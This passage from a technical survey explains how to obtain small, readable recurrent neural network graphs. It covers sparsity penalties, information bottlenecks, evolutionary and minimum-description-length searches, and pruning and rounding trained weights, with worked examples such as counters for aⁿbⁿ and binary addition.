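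The result is easier to read if each group already has a meaning. In *RNN Architecture Learning with Sparse Regularization*, Dodge, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) used "rational" RNNs, in which every hidden value is the score of its own weighted automaton. A weighted automaton is a finite-state machine that gives each transition a number, depending on the word it reads, and combines these numbers into a score for the text. Their largest automata had five states in a row. Getting from the first to the last takes at least four words, and loops on the states let the automaton skip words in between, usually lowering the score. Each automaton therefore works as a loose pattern for a phrase of up to four words.

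Dodge and colleagues made one group for each state, containing the parameters of the transitions that enter it. They trained with the penalty until the network converged, deleted every group whose length was below 0.1, and then trained the remaining weights without the penalty so they could recover from the shrinking. They had also tried optimisers that set weights to exactly zero during training, but found them unstable. The method could delete a state in the middle of a row, which would cut off all the later ones, but in their experiments the states always disappeared from the end.

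The task was to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. In one run, only three of 24 automata remained, with eight transitions in total, where 24 full-length automata would have had 96. The model was 88% accurate, 0.6 percentage points below the average of the five models it was compared with. To read an automaton, Dodge and colleagues scored every phrase in the training reviews and looked at the highest and lowest. One automaton responded to "not worth" followed by a few words and the end of the review, and another to "miserable" or "returned" near the end. The third was less coherent and seemed to respond to single words such as "bad" and "horrible".

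These graphs are small, but each transition has a separate weight for each of the hundreds of numbers that represent a word. A label like "not worth" is therefore a summary of the highest-scoring phrases rather than an interpretation of the weights. The automata also never influence one another, which makes them easy to study separately but rules out the kind of shared memory that bonsai states have. For ordinary RNNs, *Geometric sparsification in recurrent neural networks* (2024) instead uses a penalty based on geometric relations between neurons.

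### Making information expensive

Training can also penalize a network for the information it carries, regardless of the size of its weights. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) wanted small models of how animals make decisions. They trained RNNs to predict an animal's next choice and put a noisy channel, called a bottleneck, on every route by which information could reach the state or stay in it.

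A bottleneck takes a value z, multiplies it by a learned number m, and adds random noise with a learned variance σ. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the resulting distribution is from pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. For this kind of noise it works out as

cost = ½(m²z² + σ − 1 − ln σ)

If m is 0 and σ is 1, the penalty is zero and nothing about z gets through, so the bottleneck is closed. With m = 1, z = 1 and σ = 0.01, the value gets through fairly clearly and the penalty is 2.3. Each tenfold cut in σ adds about 1.15. Shrinking the signal does not avoid the penalty, because the noise then hides the signal unless σ falls too. The total loss is the prediction error plus β times the sum of all the penalties, so β sets how heavily information is penalized.

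Each network had five state values, each updated by its own small ReLU network. Each update network could read all five old values, the last choice and the last reward, with a separate bottleneck on each input. That makes 35 possible routes into the updates, plus five bottlenecks on the states themselves. The graph consists of the routes that stay open. Its nodes are more complicated than a bonsai neuron, so a reader plots each new value against the old one instead of tracing weights.

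Miller and colleagues first tested the method on artificial agents whose rules they knew. The agents repeatedly chose between two options whose chances of reward drifted over time. One agent kept a running value for each option and updated only the value of the option it chose. After training on 1,000 sessions of 500 trials, the network had two open states, and each changed only after choices of one option, as in the agent. Another agent tracked its average reward in one variable and its preference between the options in a second, which also depended on the first. The network recovered both variables and the one-way dependence between them. On a different task, the method recovered the single running total that a third agent used to compare two streams of pulses.

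Across nine values of β, with three networks at each, high values gave graphs that were too simple and predicted worse, while low values gave graphs that predicted well but had extra routes. The correct structure was the simplest one that still predicted well. Miller and colleagues report that every network with the correct number of open bottlenecks also had the correct structure.

They then fitted data from 20 rats doing the two-option task. At β = 0.003 the networks predicted about as well as the best model that people had built for these data, and at 0.001 they did slightly better and matched an LSTM. For one rat, the graph changed with β as follows:

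| β | Open states | What they tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | A mixture of seeking reward and repeating past choices |
| 0.01 | 2 | The same kind of mixture, plus a slower habit of repeating choices |
| 0.003 | 3 | Fast reward-seeking, slower repetition, and a very slow state that altered how both were updated |

The best human-made model also has a very slow component, but it affects only the choice, not the other updates. The third graph therefore suggests something new to look for in the brain. Miller and colleagues stress that a recovered model is not guaranteed to match the animal's real mechanism, and describe the method as a way of generating hypotheses. They could check which β was right for the artificial agents, but not for a rat, whose real mechanism is unknown.

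It might seem enough to train a very small network with no penalty, an approach that Ji-An, Benna and Mattar had proposed. Miller and colleagues tried this with two-unit GRUs. On the agent with separate values for each option, these often found the right two variables. On the other two agents' data, each unit's update depended on the other unit and on every input. Limiting the number of states had not limited the number of edges. (Ji-An and colleagues made further changes to their networks, which may help.)

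Small models can also miss much of what people do. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) analysed choices by 862 people among four options. The best hand-made model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, and an ordinary RNN predicted 68.3%. Replacing the hand-made model's equations with neural networks that could learn any update rule, while keeping the same connections between nodes, raised its score only to 60.8%. The models that did better had independent memory variables that could hold a richer record of the past. A penalty strong enough to leave only a few running averages could remove that record.

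### Early, late or sparse from the start

Primozic set his penalty high at first and reduced it as training went on. In the online discussion of his work, Branwen suggested the opposite: train a large network with little or no penalty, then prune it. He argued that a search should explore before it settles, and would be surprised if heavy regularisation at the start turned out to be best. (He also suggested dropping gradients for evolutionary search.)

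An early penalty can remove an edge before the network has learned to use it, while by the time a late penalty begins, the network has a working solution that may be spread over many edges and hard to shrink. A weak, constant penalty may be a reasonable compromise, since Notsawo and colleagues found that under one the network fits the data first and becomes simpler afterwards. By their formula, reducing the penalty late in training should slow the simplification. Nobody has compared these schedules on bonsai networks.

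A network can also be sparse from the start. *Selfish Sparse RNN Training* (Liu, Mocanu and colleagues, 2021) calls this sparse-to-sparse training, as opposed to dense-to-sparse training, which removes weights from a full network. Its method starts with a random set of edges and keeps the number of nonzero weights fixed throughout. After each pass through the data, it deletes a fraction of the edges, choosing those with the smallest weights, and adds the same number of new edges at random places with a starting weight of zero. The fraction gradually falls to zero, so the graph stops changing. In an LSTM, the method compares weights across all the gates when choosing which to delete, so gates with larger weights end up with more edges.

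They tested it on predicting the next word in a standard collection of newspaper text. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is still choosing between, so lower is better. All the sparse LSTMs below kept 21.8 million of 66 million weights:

| Method | Perplexity with Adam | Perplexity with sparse averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Always sparse (Liu and colleagues) | 82.85 | 71.65 |
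| Gradual pruning from dense | 87.97 | 74.84 |

"Sparse averaging" is an optimiser designed for the purpose. It averages each weight over recent steps, counting only those since the weight's edge last appeared. A dense LSTM trained with the standard version of this averaging scored 72.40, so the always-sparse network slightly beat a network three times its size. The optimiser made more difference than the choice between the two kinds of training. A sparse network whose random edges never changed scored 78.61 at best, which suggests that moving edges also matters.

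These networks are far too large to draw, and Liu and colleagues wanted to save computation, which hardly matters with 16 neurons. The method is attractive for a small graph because the number of edges is known in advance, but someone has to choose that number, whereas a penalty lets training determine it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained sparse from the start to make them readable.

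In one experiment, two copies of a network started training from the same edges and weights but with different random seeds. They ended up with very different graphs and almost the same performance. A sparse graph therefore shows one way to do the task, and another run may produce a different one.

That makes repeated restarts useful. Primozic reran training many times until he got a good starting point, which Branwen thought sounded like brute-forcing a bad strategy. Restarting is practical for networks that train in minutes or hours. If one run in ten gives a readable graph, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one. But the published graph is then the best of a batch and shows little about how a typical run turns out. Mordvintsev's counts over 1,000 runs are much better evidence of that.

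### When training fails

The two parts of the loss help show what has gone wrong. If the task loss is near zero but the penalty is still high, the network works but its graph will be hard to read, and the first thing to try is training for longer. If the penalty falls while the task loss rises, the penalty is removing edges that the network needs. The disentangled RNNs with a high β failed this way, although their graphs looked simple. A low penalty is therefore a good sign only if the network predicts as well as one trained without the penalty.

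Sometimes the task loss never comes down. Primozic's four-mode network worked only after he made it bigger, added a second cell and went through many failed attempts. He then tried to train a network to emulate a miniature CPU. The network received instructions as input and had to track the CPU's registers (its small stores of numbers) and output their values at every step, but it never learned to do this.

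As he added layers and neurons, training became slow and unstable, and the gradients exploded or vanished, an old problem with RNNs. To learn that an early input matters, training has to send a gradient back through every later step, and each step multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the activation function. With a weight of 1.5 and a slope of 1, the gradient grows more than 3,000-fold in 20 steps. On a flat part of Ameo's curve, it disappears in one step. The large weights and flat ends that make Ameo good at exact logic gates also make long computations harder to learn.

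Primozic was reasonably confident that known fixes and enough effort could make the emulator work, but he ended the project there.

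## Searching for a small graph directly

Every penalty described so far works within a maximum network size chosen beforehand. If a designer picks 16 neurons, training can only make that 16-neuron network sparser. Other methods start with a nearly empty graph and add neurons or edges as the task requires, so the search determines the graph's size.

### Growing one neuron at a time

Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, but neurons can only be added or removed whole. *Neural networks with differentiable structure* (Miconi, 2016) handles this by keeping one idle neuron that has almost no influence on the network. An L1 penalty on each neuron's outgoing weights shrinks the weights of neurons that contribute little, and a neuron counts as idle once its outgoing weights add up to less than 0.05. The program aims to keep exactly one idle neuron at all times. If training strengthens that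 neuron because the task needs it, the program adds a new one with random connections and outgoing weights that add up to exactly 0.05, so it barely affects the others. If more than one neuron is idle, the program deletes the extras. At each update, it makes either change only with a small probability, which keeps the network's size steady.

Miconi grew networks from one neuron while training them to predict the next character of a text. The easy text consisted of groups like (ababab). In the hard text, each group of six letters was the previous group reversed, with one letter changed. After 100,000 updates, the median network over 20 runs had 14 neurons for the easy text and 37 for the hard one. On the hard text, the grown networks did better than networks of fixed size, including some that had 37 neurons from the start.

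So the number of neurons increases with the difficulty of the task, but it stays well above the minimum. The easy text requires no memory of earlier characters, because the current character alone determines the probabilities for the next one, yet the typical network had 14 neurons. Miconi also counted neurons, not edges. Any neuron can connect to any neuron, including itself, so 37 neurons can have 1,369 recurrent edges.

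### Evolving the wiring

An evolutionary search doesn't need a gradient, so it can add or delete an edge outright. It keeps a population of networks, scores them, and replaces poor ones with altered copies of better ones. Branwen suggested this approach to Primozic and singled out NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves the wiring along with the weights. Primozic replied that he hardly knew the field. He had once used an automatic solver to look for weights that would make his neurons act as particular gates, but it ran for hours without finding any.

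*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, which was designed to make crossover work between networks with different wiring. Crossover builds a child from parts of two parents. Two parents may compute the same thing but list their hidden neurons in different orders, one as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. Their child could then get C, B, C and lose A. To prevent this, NEAT marks each new piece of structure when it first appears and uses the marks to match the parents' parts.

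Adding structure usually makes a network worse at first, because the weights have not had time to adjust. NEAT groups similar networks into species whose members share their scores, so a network with a new neuron competes mainly with its close relatives for a while. The search has no explicit penalty for size. Networks stay small because they start minimal and additions have to survive selection. On a standard control problem, balancing poles on a moving cart, NEAT was five times faster than a method that evolved only the weights of a fixed design.

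But NEAT does not penalize an edge that neither helps nor hurts, and someone reading the graph still has to work out that the edge does nothing. A search for readable graphs has to favor removing such edges.

### Paying for every part in bits

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, put that reason into the score. Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of minimising the bits needed to write down a model plus the bits needed to encode the data with its help. For a network G and training data D, the search minimises

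|G| + |D:G|

The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the network's predictions. If the network gave probability p to the character that actually came next, encoding that character takes −log₂ p bits: 0 if p was 1, 1 if p was 0.5, about 1.7 if p was 0.3, and infinitely many if p was 0. A network that memorises its data makes this term small and |G| large, and an empty network does the opposite. An extra edge is worth having only if it reduces the second term by more bits than it adds to |G|. Since both terms are in bits, they can be added without tuning the strength of a penalty.

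To get |G|, Lan and colleagues write the network as a string of bits. The string gives the number of units and then describes each one: its activation function, its outgoing edges and its bias, if it has one. Each edge consists of the number of the unit it leads to, its weight, and one bit for whether it acts within the time step or carries a value to the next. The activation functions have fixed prices:

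| Activation function | Output | Price in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The total, unchanged | 0 |
| Square | The total squared | 2 |
| ReLU | The total, or 0 if it is negative | 4 |
| Sigmoid | The total squeezed between 0 and 1 | 4 |
| Floor | The total rounded down | 4 |
| Step | 1 if the total is positive, otherwise 0 | 8 |

Weights are fractions, made up of a sign bit, a numerator and a denominator. The code for a whole number has a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. In a follow-up, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, write out the weight 2/5 as 1 for the sign, 11010 for the 2 and 1110101 for the 5, which makes 13 bits. The same rule gives:

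| Weight | As a fraction | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 |
| 3 | 3/1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50000 | 57 |

An L1 penalty would penalize 0.02234 the least of these and 3 the most. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) gives an extreme example of the problem, in which a network stores the whole of *War and Peace* in the digits of a single weight between 0 and 1. The L1 penalty would still be small, and the graph would show one edge.

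The bit count also partly answers Branwen's worry that Ameo's large weights carry a lot of information, since a weight of 3 takes fewer bits than a weight of 0.1. Lan and colleagues chose the number of bits for each activation function by intuition. They didn't include Ameo, so anyone adding it would have to choose a number too. In one of their networks, which Abudy puts at 139 bits, the activation functions account for only 16, so moderate changes to these numbers might not matter much there.

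Other researchers have looked for a less arbitrary measure. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, minimizing certain description-length objectives compresses any dataset optimally, up to an additive constant, as the limits on the model's resources grow. For a 139-bit network, that constant could be larger than the rest of the score.

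### The search itself

The bit count jumps whenever a fraction changes, so it has no useful slope. Lan and colleagues used a plain genetic algorithm instead. It repeatedly picks two networks at random, copies the one with the lower score, mutates the copy, and puts it in the other's place. A mutation can

- add or remove a unit, an edge or a bias,
- change the numerator, denominator or sign of a weight or bias,
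- change a unit's activation function.

There is no crossover, so NEAT's matching problem never comes up. The first networks have no hidden units, and later ones can shrink as well as grow.

Each run had 250 separate populations, called islands, of 500 networks each. The islands evolved for 25,000 generations and exchanged a few networks only occasionally, which made it less likely that one mediocre design would take over everywhere. A full run created and scored about three billion networks. The winners had so few parts that Lan and colleagues could explain them unit by unit.

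### A network that counts

The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Each string starts with #, and the network must predict each character after it, including a final #. In the training data, each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7. Since n has no upper limit, no finite-state machine can recognize the whole language, so the network needs a number that can keep growing.

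The network that evolved from 500 strings has one hidden unit, four edges and three biases:

- **The counter** is a ReLU unit with a weight of 2 from the input a, a weight of 1 from its own previous value, and a bias of −1. An a changes it by 2 − 1 = +1, and a b changes it by −1.
- **The output for b** is a step unit that reads the counter, so it is 1 as long as the counter is above zero.
- **The output for a** is 7/3, minus 3 if the current character is b.
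- **The output for #** has no incoming edges. Its bias of −15 passes through a sigmoid, which gives a constant of about 0.0000003.

To get probabilities, the program sets negative outputs to zero and divides the rest by their sum. For n = 3 the values are:

| Character read | Counter | Output a | Output b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | a |
| a | 1 | 7/3 | 1 | a 70%, b 30% |
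| a | 2 | 7/3 | 1 | a 70%, b 30% |
| a | 3 | 7/3 | 1 | a 70%, b 30% |
| b | 2 | −2/3 | 1 | b |
| b | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | b |
| b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | # |

The value 7/3 is used because 7/3 to 1 is the same ratio as 0.7 to 0.3. The tiny constant for # has almost no effect until the last row, where it is the only positive output, and dividing it by itself gives a probability of 1. The opening # would push the counter to −1, but ReLU holds it at 0, so the network needs no special starting state.

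The same table works for any n. After k a's the counter is k, after k b's it is n − k, and it reaches zero exactly at the last b. Lan and colleagues prove from this that every probability is right to within one in a million, for strings of any length. (The proof treats the counter as an exact number. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, whole numbers stay exact up to about 16.8 million.)

The evolved network for aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ uses a single counter that goes up whenever the character is not a c, although the language seems to need separate counts for the a's and the b's. Its theorem is weaker because probabilities may be off by up to 0.2 at the steps where more than one character could follow. For balanced brackets, the proof covers only which symbols are possible. The network never allows an illegal bracket, but it makes opening another bracket less likely as the nesting gets deeper, whereas in the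 real language that probability is constant.

### A network that adds

Lan and colleagues also evolved a network that adds two binary numbers of any length. At each step it reads one digit of each number, starting from the right, as people do on paper. It has two hidden units and one output:

sum = first digit + second digit + previous carry

carry = floor(sum / 2)

output digit = sum − 2 × carry

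Only the carry passes to the next step. Adding 7 (111 in binary) and 3 (011) goes as follows:

| Step | Digits | Previous carry | Sum | New carry | Output digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Read from the bottom up, the output is 1010, which is 10.

Induction shows that this works for numbers of any length. The carry entering the first step is 0, which is correct. Now suppose the carry entering some step is correct. The sum is then 0, 1, 2 or 3. The new carry is half the sum, rounded down, so it is 1 exactly when the sum is 2 or 3, as it should be. Subtracting twice the new carry from the sum leaves 0 or 1, the correct digit. The carry entering the next step is therefore correct too.

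The search found this from 400 examples, all the pairs of numbers up to 20. Primozic's non-recurrent adder needed 422 parameters for 8-bit numbers alone. The tasks differ, because a network that sees the digits one at a time can reuse the same few edges for each. The floor function also accounts for much of the difference in size. Carrying requires exactly what floor does, which is to round half the sum down, and the designers supplied that operation and counted it as only 4 bits. Gradient descent could not have used it, because floor is flat everywhere except where it jumps.

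### Against ordinary training

For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained standard RNNs by gradient descent in 84 configurations. They used three architectures (Elman networks, the plain kind, as well as GRUs and LSTMs) with 2, 4, 32 or 128 hidden values, and tried L1, L2 or no penalty. Each configuration ran three times. The table shows the best network of each type on test data, for the larger training sets:

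| Task | Evolved network | Best standard RNN |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿb²ⁿ | 100% | 99.9% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 100% | 98.9% |
| Brackets, one type | 100% | 10.8% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.3% | 89.0% |
| Binary addition | 100% | 79.4% |

The near-perfect scores in the first five rows are less impressive than they look. They count only the steps where one character is certain to come next. The test strings for aⁿbⁿ had about 500 a's on average, so a network that always predicted b, and therefore missed every ending, would also score 99.8%. The evolved network's 99.9% on aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ is also consistent with one mistake per string. With 100 training strings instead of 500, it scored 68.6% on that task. Lan and colleagues blame the search for this failure, because the other tasks show that their units can form counters, and a larger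 alphabet gives mutation more places to make a harmful change.

The bracket scores use a strict test that suits the evolved networks. To pass, a network must give every illegal symbol a probability below 0.5%. Standard RNNs compute probabilities with a function that never outputs exactly zero, and they can fail this test while predicting fairly well overall.

These comparisons change the objective, the search method and the available units all at once. A separate experiment on aⁿbⁿ changed only the objective and kept the genetic search as it was:

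| What the search minimised | Training loss | Test loss | Hidden units | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only, \|G\| | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit only, \|D:G\| | 0.373 | infinite | 126 | 299 |
| Fit plus L1 | 0.376 | 0.553 | 6 | 23 |
| Fit plus L2 | 0.375 | infinite | 6 | 33 |
| Fit plus size (MDL) | 0.381 | 0.258 | 1 | 7 |

Loss is in bits per character, and the connections include biases. An infinite loss means the network gave zero probability to a character that occurred. The MDL network fits the training data slightly worse than the other networks with hidden units, but it is the only one to reach the best possible test loss. This result is much better evidence for the objective than the 84 configurations, although it covers only one very simple task.

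### The stack that the search missed

With two types of bracket, counting is no longer enough. After "([" the next closing bracket has to be "]", so the network must remember the order in which brackets opened. Programmers use a stack for this, a list where items go on and come off at the same end.

Lan and colleagues first built a network with a working stack by hand, to confirm that one existed. It stores the whole stack as one number in base 3. Opening a bracket multiplies the number by 3 and adds 2 for "(" or 1 for "[". After "([" the number is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the last open bracket is "[". Closing it divides 7 by 3 and rounds down to 2, which stands for the remaining "(". The network has 23 units, compared with 7 to 10 in the earlier ones, and needs two extra kinds of component, a unit that multiplies its inputs and a function that takes remainders.

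They then made these parts available to the search, doubled the number of islands to 500, and provided 20,000 training strings. The best network the search found scored 148,497 bits in total, compared with 147,804 for the hand-built one.

Lower scores are better, so the correct network was ahead by 693 bits, and the search would have kept it if it had found it. If the correct network had scored worse, the objective would have been at fault, and a more thorough search would have been more likely to settle on a wrong answer. One likely reason for the failure is that evolution has to build a stack in steps that each improve the score, or at least don't hurt it much, and a part that stores brackets saves no bits until another part can read them. Lan and colleagues suggest letting a single mutation add an entire stack.

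The comparison covers only two networks, so it doesn't rule out a third that is wrong but scores better than the stack. Later work found such a case, though with far less training data.

### Starting from the right answer

If a search fails to find the correct network, researchers can start the search from that network and check whether optimizing the objective preserves it. In 2024, Lan and colleagues built an LSTM by hand that handles aⁿbⁿ for every n. They also trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations. The best of these was trained on values of n up to 21 and worked up to n = 72. At n = 73, its count had leaked so much that it predicted the end of the string one b early.

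The two networks fit the training data about equally well, so the penalty determines which has the lower total loss. With a weak L1 penalty, the lowest total loss was 250 near the hand-built network and 16.7 near the trained one. With L2 the gap was far larger. Under MDL the hand-built network scored better, at about 3,920 bits against 5,880 for the trained one. Lan and colleagues also varied the weights around the hand-built network in two random directions. With MDL, the correct, hand-built network had the lowest loss in that area, while with L1 or L2 a network that made mistakes had the lowest loss.

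Part of this result comes from how they built the LSTM. It uses weights of 127 and more to hold its internal gates fully open or shut, and L1 and L2 penalise such large weights heavily. They chose 127 over 128 because it takes fewer bits. A fairer test would start from a correct network with small weights.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, ran something close to that test. They put a perfect network into the starting population for each of six tasks, trained on 500 strings, and let evolution continue under different objectives. The last three columns show how far the final network's test loss was above the theoretical best:

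| Task | Perfect network, bits | After MDL, bits | MDL | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Brackets, one type | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% |
| Brackets, two types | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% |

The aⁿbⁿ network here is the counter described above, whose four edge weights add up to only 7. Under L1 the weights became smaller but more complicated, so their total fell to 5.46 while the network's code grew from 139 to 460 bits.

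In the fourth row, MDL replaced a perfect network with a flawed one, because the flawed one took 252 fewer bits to describe and added only 9 bits to the encoding of the data. The objective favored the flawed network because there was too little data. Deeply nested brackets are rare in 500 short strings, so a full stack saves fewer bits on the data than it adds to the network. If the extra 9 bits grew in proportion to the data, they would become about 350 bits with 20,000 strings, and the perfect network would have the lower total. An MDL search can therefore return a graph that is too simple for the real task, and you can't tell this from the graph's small size.

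Abudy and colleagues also trained three perfect networks further by gradient descent, with L1, L2 or no penalty. All of them drifted away from the solution. With no penalty, the test loss on aⁿbⁿ barely changed, but the encoding of the weights grew from 274 bits to 5,524 as simple fractions turned into long decimals. L1 did more damage on the bracket task, where the gap in test loss rose from 0.8% to 5.0%. They tried only one rather strong setting for each penalty, and did not test a nearly flat penalty like Primozic's.

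### Cost and reach

Evolving these networks takes a lot of computation for their size. Each of Abudy and colleagues' genetic runs used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, or at most about 12,000 core-hours. Their gradient runs finished in under an hour on a personal computer, and Primozic's long runs took only hours.

The evolved networks have exact weights because every weight is a simple fraction from the start. Gradient descent with a penalty tends to stop just short of such values, and even a small error can matter. A self-connection of exactly 1 keeps a count indefinitely, whereas one of 0.99 loses more than half of it in 70 steps.

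Neither approach has gone far beyond toy tasks. Evolution found networks of up to ten units but failed to find the one with 23, and Primozic's training failed on the miniature CPU. Abudy hopes for a smooth approximation to the bit count that gradient descent could follow. A simpler option would be to train a network by gradient descent and then simplify it with an MDL search, which is easier than finding a design from scratch. Such a search has already cut Abudy and colleagues' hand-built network for nested sums from 967 bits to 431 with no loss of accuracy.

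## Pruning the trained network and drawing what remains

Training leaves many weights very close to zero but none exactly zero, so a drawing of the unpruned network would still show every possible edge. To turn his trained networks into graphs, Primozic removed the smallest weights and biases, rounded what was left, and deleted every node that no longer affected the output. His simplest example is the four-neuron network that delays its input by one step and outputs −1 at the start, when there is no earlier input.

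### Fourteen weights

The network has one state node, a recurrent neuron that writes to it, and four output neurons. A final layer takes a weighted sum of those four neurons' values. These are all 14 weights after training, with the large ones in bold:

| | Recurrent neuron | Output neuron 1 | Output neuron 2 | Output neuron 3 | Output neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the current input | **1.570** | −0.00009 | 0.0002 | **0.579** | −0.00002 |
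| From the stored state | −0.0002 | −0.0002 | **0.490** | −0.0005 | **−0.898** |
| To the final output | none | −0.00003 | **0.603** | 0.0004 | **−0.872** |

Any threshold between 0.0005 and 0.49 removes the same eight weights and leaves six. The recurrent neuron keeps only its edge from the input, so the state holds only the latest input. Output neurons 2 and 4 read the state, and output neuron 3 reads the current input.

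### Choosing the threshold

The gap is easy to see here, but a larger network needs a rule for choosing the threshold. Primozic tested each graph on random inputs for tens of thousands of iterations and chose the highest threshold at which the graph still modelled the target function correctly.

This rule can also remove weights that are not near zero. Output neurons 2 and 4 both push the output in the direction opposite to the state's sign. If the tests check only the output's sign and the final layer has no large bias, the threshold could therefore rise to about 0.87, leaving a single chain of three weights (1.570, −0.898 and −0.872). That graph is easier to read, but its output is weaker, which leaves less room for later rounding errors.

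Running the graph is safer than relying on a general score of each weight's importance. According to *One-Shot Pruning of Recurrent Neural Networks by Jacobian Spectrum Evaluation*, pruning methods that worked well on non-recurrent networks typically did worse than random pruning on RNNs.

Random tests only find errors that their inputs trigger. If a graph passes 30,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. But a small weight might matter only after one particular run of 20 bits. That run has less than a 5% chance of appearing in 50,000 random steps, while a particular run of ten bits would appear about 49 times on average.

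Primozic chose a threshold for the biases in the same way. A bias has no edge, so cutting one simplifies a node's formula without changing the drawing. Cutting a bias can still do more harm than cutting a small input weight, because a bias adds the same value at every step, while the effects of a varying input may partly cancel out.

### Rounding the rest

Next, Primozic rounded the weights, biases and initial states as coarsely as the tests allowed. This quantisation makes the edge labels easier to work with, though it isn't meant to remove edges. Rounding to the nearest half would turn the five weights that matter in the delay network into 1.5, 0.5, −1, 0.5 and −1.

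Ameo makes coarse rounding risky because its curve changes direction. For example, in the piecewise-linear version of Ameo, a neuron with no bias and one weight of 1.57 turns inputs of 1 and −1 into −0.43 and 0.43. Rounding the weight to 1.5 changes the outputs to −0.5 and 0.5. Rounding it to 2 puts both weighted inputs where the curve crosses zero, so the neuron outputs 0 for either input and no longer distinguishes them.

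Rounding during training gives the other weights a chance to compensate. Primozic had done this with his binary adder, described in *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*. He periodically rounded parameters that were already close to values such as 0, 0.5 or 1, then let training continue. After several repeats, the network worked perfectly again, and the doubling pattern in its weights had become visible.

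*Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* argues for rounding weights to three values, so that an edge needs only a plus or minus sign. It cites TernaryBERT as evidence that such rounding need not ruin accuracy, although that model rounds its weights and not its activations. MIPS, a method for turning networks into Python code, first rewrites the weights in a simpler standard form.

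### Deleting what the output never uses

Cutting edges leaves some neurons with no effect. In the delay network, output neuron 1 has lost all its edges. Output neuron 3 still has an edge from the input, with a large weight of 0.579, but it has lost its edge to the final output, so the remaining edge has no effect. No threshold below 0.579 would have removed that edge.

Primozic finds such parts by searching backwards from the outputs. The search follows each edge to the node it came from and records every neuron it visits, until it finds no new ones. Anything it hasn't visited can be removed. The search has to follow dashed edges too, or the neurons that write to the states would be removed. Deleting only neurons with no outgoing edges would miss some dead parts, since two states can feed each other without either one reaching an output.

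The backward search keeps some useless nodes. If a neuron has lost all its incoming edges but still feeds the output, it contributes the same constant at every step. A person can add that constant to the next neuron's bias and delete the node.

In the delay network, the search removes output neurons 1 and 3 and leaves five solid edges and one dashed edge. The remaining graph does the same as this program:

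```
stored = -1
for bit in bits:
    output, stored = stored, bit
```

The last line sets both values at once, as the cell does, so the output is the old stored value. The program leaves out the graph's scaling and sign flips, which don't affect the answer. The program would be the same if pruning had left only one of the two parallel paths.

### Small errors that build up

The delay network tolerates aggressive pruning because every step overwrites its state. A counter adds to its old state, so its errors can accumulate.

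Suppose a counter adds 0.5 for each opening bracket and −0.498 for each closing one, with a bias of −0.001 at every step. The net changes are +0.499 and −0.499, which cancel. If pruning removes the bias, each matched pair leaves 0.002 behind. After ten pairs the error is 0.02, which is harmless, so tests on strings of 20 brackets would not reveal the problem. After 125 pairs the error is 0.25, half the value of one bracket, and the network can no longer distinguish balanced strings from unbalanced ones.

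El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, found exact requirements for the simplest counters, networks with a single state h and no activation function. At each bracket, the network multiplies h by U, then adds a if the bracket is opening or b if it is closing. They proved that U must be 1 and a must be −b for h to end at zero on every string with equal numbers of the two brackets, in any order, and on no other string.

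The proof needs only a few short strings. For "()" to end at zero, b must equal −Ua. Both "(())" and "()()" must also end at zero, and setting their final values equal gives b − a = U(b − a), so either U = 1 or a = b. If a = b, the first condition gives U = −1, but then "((", which is unbalanced, would also end at zero. So U must be 1, and the first condition then gives a = −b.

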